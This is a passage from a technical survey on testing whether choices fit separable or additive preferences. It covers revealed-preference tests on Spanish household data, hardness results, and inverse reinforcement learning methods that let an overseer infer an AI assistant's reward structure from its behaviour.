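A tie would require both conditions, which is impossible because the δ's are positive. If day 2's purchase is strictly better, only the first condition applies (as a strict inequality), and the earlier solution, δ₁ = δ₂ = D = 1, satisfies it. The program finds such a solution without anyone having to guess the S's in advance.

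Eight purchases need 56 of these variables, which have about 7 × 10¹⁶ possible settings. A solver avoids trying them all by first letting the variables take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. If this program has no solution, neither does the original problem. If it has a solution with fractional values, the solver fixes one variable at 0, then at 1, and repeats the process for each. Whenever a linear program has no solution, the solver rules out every setting consistent with the variables fixed so far. The number of cases can still grow exponentially, but the solver always finishes with the right answer.

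Because the program tests Varian's conditions, it still rejects data that fit only a non-concave utility, such as Quah's six-observation example.

### What 1,585 Spanish households showed

Cherchye and colleagues applied the program to a Spanish spending survey, using the 1,585 households with records for eight consecutive quarters. The data covered 15 kinds of nondurable goods. They tested whether everything except food, alcohol and restaurants formed a separable group.

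| Test | Households that passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GARP for all goods | 1,445 | 91% |
| GARP for all goods and within the group (necessary) | 1,323 | 83% |
| Integer program (exact) | 853 | 54% |
| Fleissig and Whitney's version (sufficient) | 794 | 50% |
| Varian's three steps (sufficient) | 636 | 40% |

A researcher who used only the necessary conditions would have accepted 470 households that fail the exact test. Varian's three steps miss 217 of the households that pass the exact test, while Fleissig and Whitney's version misses 59.

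The quick tests settle about two-thirds of the cases. The necessary conditions reject 262 households and Fleissig and Whitney's test accepts 794, which leaves 529 for the integer program. An overseer with many logs could use the same order and run the slow integer program only on the cases the quick tests don't settle.

Not one household passed the test for homothetic separability. In every case, the purchases within the group already ruled out a homothetic sub-utility.

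These pass rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often random choices would pass. The power of a test is the probability that it rejects behaviour that doesn't fit the hypothesis, here random purchases. For each household, Cherchye and colleagues generated 1,000 random series of purchases that spent its eight actual budgets in full. On average, about 48 percent of the random series failed the test for weak separability, and 11 percent failed GARP.

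So random purchases pass the test for weak separability about 52 percent of the time, and the real households passed 54 percent of the time. This is very weak evidence that Spanish households have separable preferences. GARP does little better, with 91 percent of households passing against 89 percent of random series.

Cherchye and colleagues suggest that the averages may hide two subgroups of households, one that separability describes rather well and one that it describes poorly. They base this on a score for each household, which is its result (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure) minus the share of its random series that pass. For weak separability, many scores were strongly negative and many others strongly positive. But a pass always gives a positive score and a failure a negative one, so random purchases would also produce two clusters. Testing the same households on new purchases would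 be better evidence, because a real subgroup should keep passing.

Power also matters when choosing which hypothesis to test. About 80 percent of the households passed a test for separability in prices, the version that most statistical studies of demand examine. But the test rejected only 16 percent of random series, so the higher pass rate may only mean that this test is easier to pass.

### Running times

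With eight purchases, the integer program took about 0.02 seconds on an ordinary laptop. To time it on larger data, Cherchye and colleagues pooled households whose male and female members had the same ages, and treated each pool as a single consumer. These are some of the results:

| Purchases | Data sets | Passed | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 152 | 84 | 0.02 |
| 16 | 87 | 5 | 0.10 |
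| 24 | 49 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 32 | 38 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 64 | 14 | 0 | 5.2 |
| 120 | 2 | 0 | 50.5 |

(The original table labels the passes as a rate, but they must be counts, since one percent of 49 data sets is less than one data set.)

Testing 120 purchases in less than a minute is encouraging for an NP-complete problem, but all 174 pools with 32 or more purchases failed, so the longer times are only for rejections. Some of those rejections may have been easy, because households have different tastes and a pool of them may violate GARP itself, which a much simpler test would detect. The study gives no times for large data sets that pass, or for large ones that satisfy the necessary conditions but fail the exact test.

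It is also hard to predict from these times how long a larger log would take. Going from 8 to 16 purchases multiplied the time by about 4, from 16 to 32 by about 6, and from 32 to 64 by about 9. If the time grew like a fixed power of the number of purchases, this factor would eventually level off, but it has shown no sign of doing so yet. A log with 10,000 decisions would need about 100 million yes-or-no variables, compared with 14,280 for 120 purchases.

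### Working without an exact test

The hardness result still affects which tests researchers use. In their May 2026 study of data with many goods, Crawford and Tian tested weak separability only by checking GARP overall and within each group. These checks give an upper bound on the share of possible purchases that fit weak separability.

Their simulations with 24 goods used ten purchases, with price variation based on the grocery shopping of 2,100 households around Denver. Without separability, 99.96 percent of random series satisfied GARP, so the test could hardly reject anything. Dividing the goods into groups made a large difference:

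| Grouping | Additive (exact) | Weak (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Three groups of eight | 66% | 73% |
| Six groups of four | 0.5% | 7% |

The additive figures are also lower bounds for weak separability. So with three groups, between 66 and 73 percent of random datasets would pass an exact test of weak separability, and the lack of such a test matters little. With six groups, the share is between 0.5 and 7 percent, so a researcher can't tell whether random data would pass one time in 200 or one time in 14.

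The integer program handles only one separable group, and Crawford and Tian needed every group to be separable, so it wouldn't have closed this gap directly, even though it would run very quickly on ten purchases. Each group has its own δ's, so multiplying an inequality by one group's δ leaves ratios of δ's in front of the other groups' S's, which makes the inequality quadratic again.

### Measuring how far data are from rational

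All these tests only give a pass or fail, so a single mistake in a log of thousands of decisions can make the whole log fail. An alternative is to find the smallest number of observations to remove so that the rest pass. Boodaghians and Vetta (2015) proved in *Testing Consumer Rationality using Perfect Graphs and Oriented Discs* that this can be hard even without requiring separability. For GARP, the problem takes polynomial time with two goods but is NP-complete with three.

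With two goods, if the revealed preferences contain a cycle, some pair of purchases directly contradict each other. So one can list the contradictory pairs and look for the smallest set of purchases that includes at least one from each pair. This problem, called vertex cover, is also NP-complete for arbitrary lists of pairs. But Boodaghians and Vetta proved that the pairs that can arise with two goods always form a perfect graph, and vertex cover on perfect graphs can be solved in polynomial time.

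Three goods allow longer cycles in which no two purchases contradict each other. Suppose the assistant buys searches, checks and test runs on three days:

| | Prices | Bundle | Cost of day 1's bundle | Cost of day 2's bundle | Cost of day 3's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 2, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 0 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Day 2 | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Day 3 | 1, 1, 2 | 2, 0, 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

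The bundle chosen on day 1 is revealed preferred to day 2's, day 2's to day 3's, and day 3's to day 1's. The three days together violate GARP, although any two of them satisfy it. Boodaghians and Vetta used the extra freedom of a third good to encode a version of 3SAT.

When there are at least as many goods as purchases, any pattern of revealed preferences can occur, and no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a factor of 1.36 of the smallest number of removals unless P = NP. Boodaghians and Vetta added that no constant factor is achievable if the Unique Games Conjecture is true. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof of that conjecture, one of the results Fortnow (2026) lists in *Open No More*, so this stronger limit now also holds unless P = NP.

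An overseer's log of pairwise choices between plans has the same problem. Each choice can be drawn as an arrow from one plan to another, and the arrows can form any pattern. Finding the fewest choices to remove so that no loops remain is another classic NP-complete problem.

Measuring how large the violations are can be easier than counting them. For weak separability, Cherchye and colleagues allow every cost comparison to be wrong by up to F credits and look for the smallest F that makes the data pass. They still have to solve an integer program for each value of F they try. They used this method to check whether survey errors could explain the failures. If recorded quantities have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 percent, they can still reject separability at the 5 percent level for only about 4 percent of the 732 households that failed the exact test. Their procedure is deliberately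 conservative about rejecting separability, so more of the failures may be real.

For an additive reward, the overseer can let each inequality in the linear program fall short by some amount and minimize the total shortfall. This is still a linear program, so it can be solved quickly even when the log contains mistakes. But the solution with the smallest total shortfall may not contradict the fewest choices, because several small shortfalls can add up to less than one large one.

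## Testing whether a known policy fits an additive reward

A log shows only what the assistant did on the jobs that came up. Suppose the overseer instead knows the assistant's whole policy and the environment, meaning the probability of each next state after each action. If the environment is small, the overseer can usually test whether the policy fits an additive reward by solving linear constraints. This applies both to sums over time steps and to sums over attributes such as helpfulness, cost and risk.

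### Sums over time

Every Markov reward gives a return that is a sum over time steps, so testing for separability over time means checking whether some Markov reward explains the behaviour. Such a reward always exists for a single deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. A reward of 1 for the policy's action in each state and 0 for every other action makes that policy optimal.

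The question has more content for a set of policies. For example, the overseer may find that different copies of the assistant follow different policies, and want one reward that makes exactly those policies optimal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* answers this with a linear program:

1. List the neighbours of the set. A neighbour is a policy outside the set that differs from some policy in the set in exactly one state.
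2. For each policy in the set and each neighbour, compute the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. Multiplying these numbers by the rewards and adding up gives the policy's return, which is therefore linear in the unknown rewards.
3. Require every policy in the set to have the same return, and every neighbour to fall short of it by at least ε.
4. Find the rewards, within some fixed bounds, that make ε as large as possible. If ε is positive, these rewards work. Otherwise no Markov reward does.

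Comparing the set with its neighbours is much cheaper than comparing it with every other policy. With ten states and three actions there are 59,049 deterministic policies, but each one has only 20 neighbours. (The paper's own bound on the neighbours leaves out the number of states, but the count is still polynomial.)

Checking the neighbours is enough because changing the action in a single state can improve any policy that isn't optimal, and repeating this leads to an optimal policy. A path of such improvements that starts in the set can't leave it, because the first policy outside would be a neighbour, and every neighbour is worse. So the set contains an optimal policy, and since its members all have the same return, they are all optimal. A path that starts outside has to pass through a neighbour to enter the set, so no outside policy is better than the best neighbour.

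The paper's main example of a set that fits no Markov reward resembles the logical function XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Suppose the assistant has two jobs in a row and sends each to reviewer A or reviewer B. The state records only which job it is on. The two policies in the set use a different reviewer for each job, so they are AB and BA, and their neighbours are AA and BB. Whatever the rewards are,

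return(AA) + return(BB) = return(AB) + return(BA),

because each reviewer handles each job once on both sides. If AB and BA have the same return and both neighbours fall short of it by ε, then the left side is smaller than the right by 2ε, so ε can't be positive. The leak penalty failed to be a sum over state variables for the same reason, with "confidential" and "sent" in place of the two jobs.

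The result depends on what the state records. If the state also recorded who reviewed the first job, a reward of 1 for choosing the other reviewer on the second job would be Markov and would make exactly the right behaviour optimal.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a criterion for sets that may include randomized policies. Some Markov reward makes exactly the policies in a set optimal if and only if the set consists of every policy that keeps to some list of allowed actions for each state. The set containing only AB and BA fails because those policies together allow both reviewers on both jobs, so the set would also have to include AA and BB. By the same criterion, no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

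Using more than one reward avoids the XOR problem. Miura (2023) proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that a Markov reward with several dimensions can characterize any non-degenerate set of deterministic policies. In the example, suppose one reward counts uses of reviewer A, another counts uses of reviewer B, and the discount factor is 0.9. AB and BA then score at least 0.9 on both rewards, while AA and BB each score 0 on one of them.

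Sets of policies that fit no Markov reward are common. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* drew 200 random sets of policies for each of many settings, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting some sets failed, and more failed when the policies in a set differed more from one another. A few failures are less interesting because they involve policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats these policies as interchangeable because they lead to the same outcomes.

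### Rewards that depend only on the state

Even a single policy can fail the test if the reward must depend only on the state, not the action. Suppose there are two folders, and at each step the assistant can stay where it is or move to the other. It always moves. For moving to be strictly better in both folders, each folder would have to be more valuable than the other, which is impossible.

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse rewards of this kind for a known deterministic policy. Each alternative action in each state gives one linear inequality, which requires that switching to that action once not increase the return. To rule out a reward of zero everywhere, Komanduru and Honorio require every alternative to be worse by some margin. (They also describe a case in which no nonzero reward satisfies the original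 inequalities. It can't occur, because a reward that is the same in every state makes every policy optimal.)

The overseer can make the test stricter by observing the same agent in several environments. The linear program then includes the constraints from all of them and still takes polynomial time. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* gives an example with a starting state that leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. In the first environment, the first action then keeps the agent in its current state, and the second moves it between states 1 and 2. In the second environment, these effects are swapped. The agent takes the first action in state 1 and the second in state 2 in both environments, so it settles in state 1 in the first environment and in state 2 in the second. A reward on states can explain either behaviour alone, but no single reward explains both.

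### Rewards with only a few values

The linear program allows rewards to be any real numbers. If the rewards have to come from a small set, a version of the problem becomes NP-hard. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* proves this for rewards of 0 and 1, where the input is a list of policy pairs and the first policy in each pair must be worse than the second.

The proof is another reduction from 3SAT. The agent makes a single choice, and each action leads at random to one of several final outcomes, each with a reward of 0 or 1.

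- Two outcomes serve as constants. The action that leads to one of them must be better than the action that leads to the other, so their rewards have to be 1 and 0.
- Each variable x has two outcomes, "x" and "not-x", and an action that leads to either with probability ½. This action must be strictly worse than a sure 1 and strictly better than a sure 0, so exactly one of the two outcomes has a reward of 1.
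- Each clause has an action that leads to its three literals with equal probability. This action must be better than a sure 0, so at least one of the literals has a reward of 1.

(The paper handles clauses of negated literals separately and gets the direction of one comparison wrong. Treating every clause as above fixes this.)

If the rewards can be any real numbers, giving every literal a reward of ½ satisfies all the requirements for any formula. The difficulty comes from requiring each reward to be 0 or 1. An overseer who asks whether a policy fits a pass-or-fail score for each outcome may therefore face a much harder problem than one who allows scores in between.

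### Action probabilities

If a policy takes better actions more often, according to a known rule, it gives equations that the reward must satisfy. These equations contain much more information than the inequalities, which are all we get from a policy that always takes a best action.

The usual rule comes from entropy-regularized reinforcement learning. At each step the agent earns its reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, equal to the entropy of its action probabilities. Write V(s) for the highest expected total it can achieve from state s, bonuses included. If the bonus has a weight of 1, the optimal policy takes action a with probability

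π(a|s) = exp(r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s)),

where E is the average over the next state s′. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

Cao and colleagues proved that one can replace V here with any function ν of the state, and the resulting reward still produces exactly the same policy. The rewards consistent with a known policy are therefore exactly those of the form

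r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + ν(s) − γE[ν(s′)],

with one free number ν(s) for each state. With ten states and three actions, a reward consists of 30 numbers, and the policy leaves ten of them free.

In the script example, the assistant's reward was −1 for testing, 10 for running a tested script and 4 for running an untested one. An assistant that always takes the better action tests every time, which shows only that x + 0.9y ≥ z. An entropy-regularized assistant tests about 98.2 percent of the time, and the logarithm of the odds, 0.982 to 0.018, is 4. This gives the equation

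x + 0.9y − z = 4.

The true rewards satisfy it. Three zeros don't, and neither do 5, −3 and 1, although both satisfied the inequality.

### Sums over attributes

To test whether a known policy fits a sum over attributes, the overseer looks for an additive reward among the consistent ones. For every state and action, this requires

f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ = log π(a|s) + ν(s) − γE[ν(s′)],

where each f depends on only one attribute of the state or action. The unknowns are the values of the f's and the ν's. They are multiplied only by known numbers, so these are ordinary linear equations, and an additive reward fits exactly when they have a solution. (Whether the agent's own reward is the one they give is a separate matter.)

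For one-step jobs with a single starting state, ν is a constant. In this example, the assistant chooses among four plans described by two yes-or-no attributes, a and b. The table compares an additive reward with one in which the attributes interact.

| a | b | Reward a + 2b | Probability | Reward a + 2b + ab | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.032 | 0 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.087 | 1 | 0.041 |
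| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.237 | 2 | 0.112 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.644 | 4 | 0.831 |

Additivity here is a single equation on the cross-ratio of the probabilities:

π(0,0) × π(1,1) / (π(1,0) × π(0,1)) = 1.

The first assistant satisfies the condition. For the second, the ratio is e, or about 2.7, because the interaction adds 1 to the reward of the last plan. Both assistants choose that plan most often, so their top choice would not distinguish them, and neither would their full ranking of the plans.

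Choice probabilities can also distinguish the agent with reward x·s from the one with reward log x + log s. If each agent always took its best option, no record of one-step choices between certain outcomes could distinguish them. When x and s can each be 1 or 2, the cross-ratio is e for the agent with reward x·s and 1 for the other.

The same equation works when one attribute belongs to the state. Suppose the assistant either sends a file or holds it, and gets a reward of −10 for sending a confidential file and 0 otherwise. It sends ordinary files half the time and confidential ones about once in 22,000 cases. If the task ends after that choice, an additive reward would require the same odds of sending for both kinds of file.

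The test assumes that the agent's randomness has the entropy-regularized form. Suppose an agent with the additive reward a + 2b instead takes the best plan 97 percent of the time and each of the others 1 percent of the time. Its cross-ratio is 97, so the test would wrongly reject additivity. The policy alone can't reveal the mistake, because any policy that gives every action a positive probability fits some reward under the entropy-regularized rule.

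Jobs with several steps need the full equations, not only the cross-ratio. Suppose there is no penalty for sending a confidential file, but sending one leads to a clean-up job with a reward of −10. This reward is additive, with one term for clean-up. With γ = 0.9, the assistant sends confidential files about once in 8,100 cases, so the odds of sending still differ between the two kinds of file. A test using only the cross-ratio would wrongly reject additivity, but the full equations hold with ν = −10 for the clean-up state.

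In this environment, however, the full equations can be satisfied whatever the odds of sending. The clean-up state has only one action, so its single equation allows any value of ν, and some value will fit whatever difference in odds the overseer finds. A pass is informative only when there are too many equations for the unknowns to fit every possible policy. With three yes-or-no attributes in the state and three actions available everywhere, there are 24 equations. If the reward has one number for each attribute and one for each action, there are 14 unknowns, so at least ten restrictions remain.

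*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses similar equations for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Given two agents with the same reward in different environments, it solves for both value functions and the feature weights by least squares. Least squares returns an answer even when no weighted sum fits, so an overseer using it as a test should check that the answer satisfies the equations exactly.

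For one-step jobs, a known policy makes weak separability easy to test too. The policy's probabilities determine the complete ranking of the plans, so the overseer only needs to check that the ranking within the group stays the same whatever values the attributes outside it take. The NP-hardness proofs relied on data that left this ranking undetermined. With several steps, the free ν's can make it undetermined again. Each pair of risk profiles must then rank in the same order everywhere, but either order is allowed, and an either-or condition like this isn't a linear constraint.

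### Many attributes and unknown groupings

Solving the equations takes time polynomial in the number of states, which grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Thirty yes-or-no attributes give more than a billion states. An additive reward over them has only 31 free numbers, but the equations still contain a separate ν for every state.

A compact description of the environment sometimes helps. Dexter and colleagues handle a state that can be any number between −1 and 1. If k basis functions describe the transitions accurately enough, the number of variables and constraints in their linear program is proportional to k. With many attributes, though, k may become very large.

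An overseer who doesn't know the grouping again has 115,975 possible groupings to test for ten attributes. An overseer who only wants to know whether the reward splits at all can test just the 511 ways of dividing the attributes into two groups, because a reward that splits into more than two groups also splits into two. This number still roughly doubles with every added attribute.

A much faster method works for one-step jobs. The overseer checks whether the cross-ratio of each of the 45 pairs of attributes is 1 at every setting of the other eight. If a pair fails, its two attributes belong in the same group, as do attributes linked by a chain of failing pairs. This gives the finest grouping that fits. The method doesn't work directly for jobs with several steps, because whether two attributes interact can depend on the choice of ν, as it did for confidentiality and sending. The obvious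 approach is then to search through the groupings, though there may be a faster one.

### Unknown features and changing rewards

If the overseer doesn't know the features either, each unknown weight multiplies an unknown feature, and the equations are no longer linear. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) studies this problem for rewards that are a weighted sum of the same features at every time step, with weights that may change from step to step.

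The rewards at each time step form one column of a matrix. If K features are enough, the matrix has rank at most K, so finding the fewest features means finding the consistent rewards whose matrix has the lowest rank. Minimizing rank is hard in general, so the method instead minimizes the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. This is a convex problem that can be solved efficiently, but the result isn't guaranteed to have the lowest possible rank.

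The researchers tested this on an agent in a 5-by-5 grid whose interest in reaching home and reaching water varied over 50 steps. The method recovered both features well after they aligned its output with the true features. Some alignment was unavoidable because many different pairs of features span the same set of rewards.

Each feature can depend on everything in the state, so a low rank doesn't mean that the reward splits into helpfulness, cost and risk. The method also gives information about features only through the way their weights vary. If the reward never changes, all the columns are the same and the rank is at most 1, however complicated the reward is.

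Shehab and colleagues solve the related problem of finding the consistent rewards that change as few times as possible, exactly and in polynomial time. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, finding the longest final stretch that a single constant reward can explain, then starting a new stretch before it. Making each stretch as long as possible minimises the number of changes because whether a constant reward fits a stretch doesn't depend on what comes afterwards. If the later values change, one can add the same function of the state to every ν in the stretch and adjust the constant reward to match.

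The algorithm needs a very accurate policy. In tests on the same grid with five true changes, Shehab and colleagues compared the algorithm's results using the exact policy with its results using policies estimated from recorded trajectories. The agreement score is 1 when the algorithm finds the right stretches and averages 0 for random guesses.

| Trajectories | Agreement | Changes found |
|---|---|---|
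| Exact policy | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 8,000,000 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.73 | 3.5 |
| 200,000 | 0.39 | 1.1 |

With less data, the algorithm allows for more error in the policy, so a simpler reward can fit it. An overseer who tests for additivity using estimated probabilities has the same problem, because small samples make it easier for an additive reward to pass the test.

Rare actions require especially many observations, because the equations use the logarithm of each probability. If the assistant takes an action once in 22,000 cases, estimating its probability with a typical error of 10 percent requires about 2.2 million observations. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves bounds on how errors in the estimated policy affect the inferred reward, for one least-squares method.

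### Rewards that depend on history

When no Markov reward fits, the agent's reward may depend on its history. A reward machine describes such a reward using a finite number of nodes as memory. It moves between nodes as certain events occur, and the reward depends on the current node and the event. For the two reviewers, the machine needs one node for the start and one for each possible first reviewer. It gives a reward of 1 if the second reviewer differs from the first.

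A reward machine with no limit on its number of nodes could fit anything, because it could have a separate node for every history. But *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) notes that it is NP-complete to decide whether a reward machine with at most k nodes fits a given sample of events and rewards.

This result goes back to work on finite automata, simple machines that read a string of symbols. Lingg, de Oliveira Oliveira and Wolf point out in *Learning from Positive and Negative Examples* (2022) that Gold's standard 1978 proof was about Mealy machines, which, like reward machines, produce an output at each step.

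Related results for automata suggest that neither approximation nor simpler data would help much. For automata that only accept or reject strings, *Pre-Reduction Graph Products* (2014) proves that it is NP-hard to come within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the size of the smallest machine that fits n examples, for any positive ε. Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara (2026) show in *Learning Deterministic Finite-State Machines from the Prefixes of a Single String* that learning remains NP-complete when every example is a prefix of the same string.

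The reward-machine result is for an observer who sees a sample of the rewards, so it doesn't automatically apply to an overseer who knows the policy but sees no rewards. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) studies that case. It assumes that the observer knows the agent's action probabilities in each state after every sequence of events up to some length. If two sequences lead to different probabilities in the same state, they must have led to different nodes.

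A solver for logical formulas then looks for a machine that keeps all such pairs apart, starting with one node and adding more until it succeeds. Once the machine is known, the state and the node together make the reward Markov again, and finding the rewards is a linear problem. (Using such a solver doesn't by itself show that the problem is hard.)

Sequences of length |S| × u² are always enough, where |S| is the number of states and u is the largest number of nodes allowed. If the true machine and a candidate run side by side, they can reach at most |S| × u² combinations of a state and two nodes, so a longer sequence must repeat one of them. Cutting out the loop leaves a shorter sequence that ends in the same combination.

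For an agent that patrols four rooms in order on a 4-by-4 grid, this bound is 16 × 4² = 256 steps, and no computer could list every sequence that long. In practice, six steps were enough. At that length, there were 7,264 pairs of sequences that the machine had to distinguish, and the solver found the right machine in 0.81 seconds.

The problem grows quickly if the observer also doesn't know which features of the state count as events. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) tried this on the same patrol task in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*. At a depth of nine steps there were 382,000 sequences of states and about 414 million pairs to keep apart, which took up almost 25 gigabytes. The whole computation took about two hours.

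They reduced this by choosing which sequences to examine. Their method keeps a list of candidate machines and looks for pairs of sequences that end at the same node in half of the candidates and at different nodes in the other half. It then checks how the agent's policy behaves after each sequence. The method needed 292,000 pairs and 0.15 gigabytes, and took about half as long. When it compared 200 candidates at a time, it recovered the correct machine, apart from the names of its nodes and events, in 96.6 percent of trials. The saving depends on researchers being able to find out what the agent would do after any sequence they choose, including ones that would rarely appear in a log.

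## Whether the recovered parts of a reward are the agent's own

If a known policy passes the test for additivity, some additive reward fits it, but the agent's own reward may have different parts or no separate parts at all. That possibility hardly matters to an overseer who only wants a compact description of past behaviour, but it matters a lot to one who wants to know whether the agent is sensitive to risk or what it will do on a new kind of task.

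### Constants and potential shaping

The mildest ambiguity is that constants can move between the parts. If f(a) + g(b) fits the behaviour, so does the sum of f(a) + 5 and g(b) − 5. If the terms depend on different variables, only constants can move between them without changing the total. Suppose f(a) + g(b) = F(a) + G(b) for all a and b. Then f(a) − F(a) equals G(b) − g(b) for all a and b, so both differences are constant. An overseer can therefore say how much worse one level of risk is than another, but must choose a zero point to say how much risk contributes to a plan's total. If two terms share a variable, whole functions of that variable can move between them, which is why Jang and colleagues needed an extra criterion to split a task reward from its residual.

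Potential shaping is a larger ambiguity, because it changes the total reward as well. A potential Φ gives each state a number, and shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Over a whole run these additions cancel, apart from −Φ at the starting state, which the agent's choices don't affect. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping leaves optimal policies unchanged, and Gleave and Toyer prove the same for entropy-regularized agents. These agents' action probabilities depend only on the differences between the values of the actions in a state, and shaping lowers all of those values by the same amount, Φ(s).

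In the script example, give the state "tested" a potential of 6 and every other state a potential of 0. Testing then gains 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, and running a tested script loses 6. Here are the original reward and the shaped one, each written as a sum over the same three features:

| | Running a script | Testing | Extra for running untested | Return: test, then run | Return: run at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
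| Risk-penalty reward | 10 | −1 | −6 | 8 | 4 |
| Testing-bonus reward | 4 | 4.4 | 0 | 8 | 4 |

Both rewards give each course of action the same return, so they lead to the same policy. But under the risk-penalty reward the assistant tests to avoid risk, while under the testing-bonus reward it is indifferent to risk and values testing for its own sake. An overseer cannot determine from a log of these jobs, however long, which reward the assistant has.

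### Separability belongs to a class of rewards

Shaping can also destroy separability. Suppose the state records two yes-or-no attributes, a and b, and the reward is a + 2b, which is additive. Shaping it with the potential Φ(a, b) = a·b gives

a + 2b + γa′b′ − ab,

where a′ and b′ describe the next state. Consider the moves that end in the state (0, 0), so that the γ term is zero:

| a | b | Original reward | Shaped reward |
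|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

In an additive reward, the top and bottom rows must add up to the same total as the two middle rows. Both totals are 3 for the original reward, but they are 2 and 3 for the shaped reward, so the shaped reward is not additive. Shaping can also remove weak separability. With the potential 3ab, a = 1 is better than a = 0 by 1 when b = 0 and worse by 2 when b = 1, so the ranking of a's values depends on b.

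Because the two rewards produce identical behaviour, observing it can reveal only the class of equivalent rewards. The overseer should therefore ask whether any reward in that class is separable. The linear equations for a known policy already test this, because they leave the function ν free.

An overseer can get the wrong answer by instead running a standard algorithm and checking only the one reward it returns. In an earlier example, the reward was additive, and sending a confidential file led to a clean-up job with a reward of −10. Shaping that reward with a potential of −10 on the clean-up state gives a reward of −9 for sending a confidential file and 0 for the clean-up. The shaped reward fits exactly the same behaviour, but it isn't additive in confidentiality and sending.

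For an entropy-regularized agent with a known policy, the reward is determined up to shaping in states the agent can reach. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to very general state and action spaces and adds that rewards can also change freely in situations that never arise under the policy. This makes it easier to accept additivity by mistake. If only three of the four combinations of a and b occur, an additive reward can match any three values. It then predicts the fourth, but the data don't support that prediction over one that includes an interaction.

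### More than one environment

An overseer can distinguish the two explanations of testing by observing the assistant under two discount factors while its reward stays the same. As before, let x, y and z be the rewards for testing, running a tested script and running an untested one. An entropy-regularized assistant's log-odds of testing are then x + γy − z. At γ = 0.9, both rewards in the table give log-odds of 4. At γ = 0.5, the risk-penalty reward gives 0, so the assistant tests half the time, while the testing-bonus reward gives 2.4, so it tests about 92 percent of the time. If the overseer observes log-odds of 4 and 0, subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.4y = 4, so y = 10. An overseer who can't change the discount factor could instead cancel some jobs after the test, which changes the equation in the same way if the assistant expects the cancellations.

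Cao and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose two rewards both fit an agent in two environments. Their difference must then be a shaping term in each environment, so for some functions w and v of the state,

w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = v(s) − γ̃Ẽ[v(s′)]

for every state and action, where γ̃ and Ẽ belong to the second environment. If this equation holds only when w or v is constant, the two policies determine the reward up to a constant (or no single reward fits both). With ten states and three actions there are 30 equations in 20 unknowns, so the condition is likely to hold if the actions have varied enough effects.

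The script example doesn't quite meet it. The overseer learns y, but x and z can still rise or fall together, because the assistant collects exactly one of them on every job and never returns to the starting state.

The environments also have to differ enough. An error of 0.1 in the difference between the log-odds moves the estimate of y by 0.25 when the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5, but by 10 when they are 0.9 and 0.89.

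A deadline can replace a second environment. If the reward stays the same but the agent has a fixed number of steps, its policy changes as time runs out, and each change gives the observer more equations for the reward. Cao and colleagues give an example with three states, in which A leads to B or C, B leads to A, and C leads to B. Seven steps are enough to determine the reward up to a constant, provided the observer knows the reward for the final state.

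Economists more often narrow the class by assumption. As Rawat and Rust explain, knowing the reward of one "anchor" action in each state is enough to recover the rewards of all the others. But the recovered rewards fit the data perfectly even if the assumed values are wrong, so no one can detect a mistake from the data. An overseer who assumes that running a script is worth 4, whether or not the script has been tested, will recover the testing-bonus reward exactly.

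### Rewards that depend only on the state

Another way to narrow the class is to assume that the reward depends only on the current state. Suppose each action leads to a definite next state. The reward is then the same for every action in a state, so it cancels when one compares two of them:

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = γ(V(sₐ) − V(s_b)),

where sₐ and s_b are the states that actions a and b lead to. The odds between two actions therefore reveal the difference in value between their next states. If all states are linked, in the sense described earlier, these differences chain together, so the observer can work out V up to a constant, and from V the reward.

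Cao and colleagues prove that when transitions are deterministic and some state-only reward fits, the policy determines that reward up to a constant if and only if all states are linked.

On the checkerboard, every action moves the agent to a square of the other colour. With γ = 0.9, adding 9 to the reward on every white square and subtracting 10 on every black one never affects a decision, because an agent on a white square gains 9 now and loses 0.9 × 10 = 9 at the next step, whichever way it goes. But if the original reward was the row number plus the column number, the new one isn't additive, because a square's colour depends on its row and column jointly. Letting the agent stay where it is links all the squares and rules out this change. Only a constant remains free, and adding a constant can't affect additivity. Separability is then a property of the reward itself again, though constants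 can still move between its parts.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu and colleagues introduced, tries to exploit this result in practice. It trains a policy to imitate the demonstrator, and a classifier to tell the two apart. Inside the classifier is a function of the form

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

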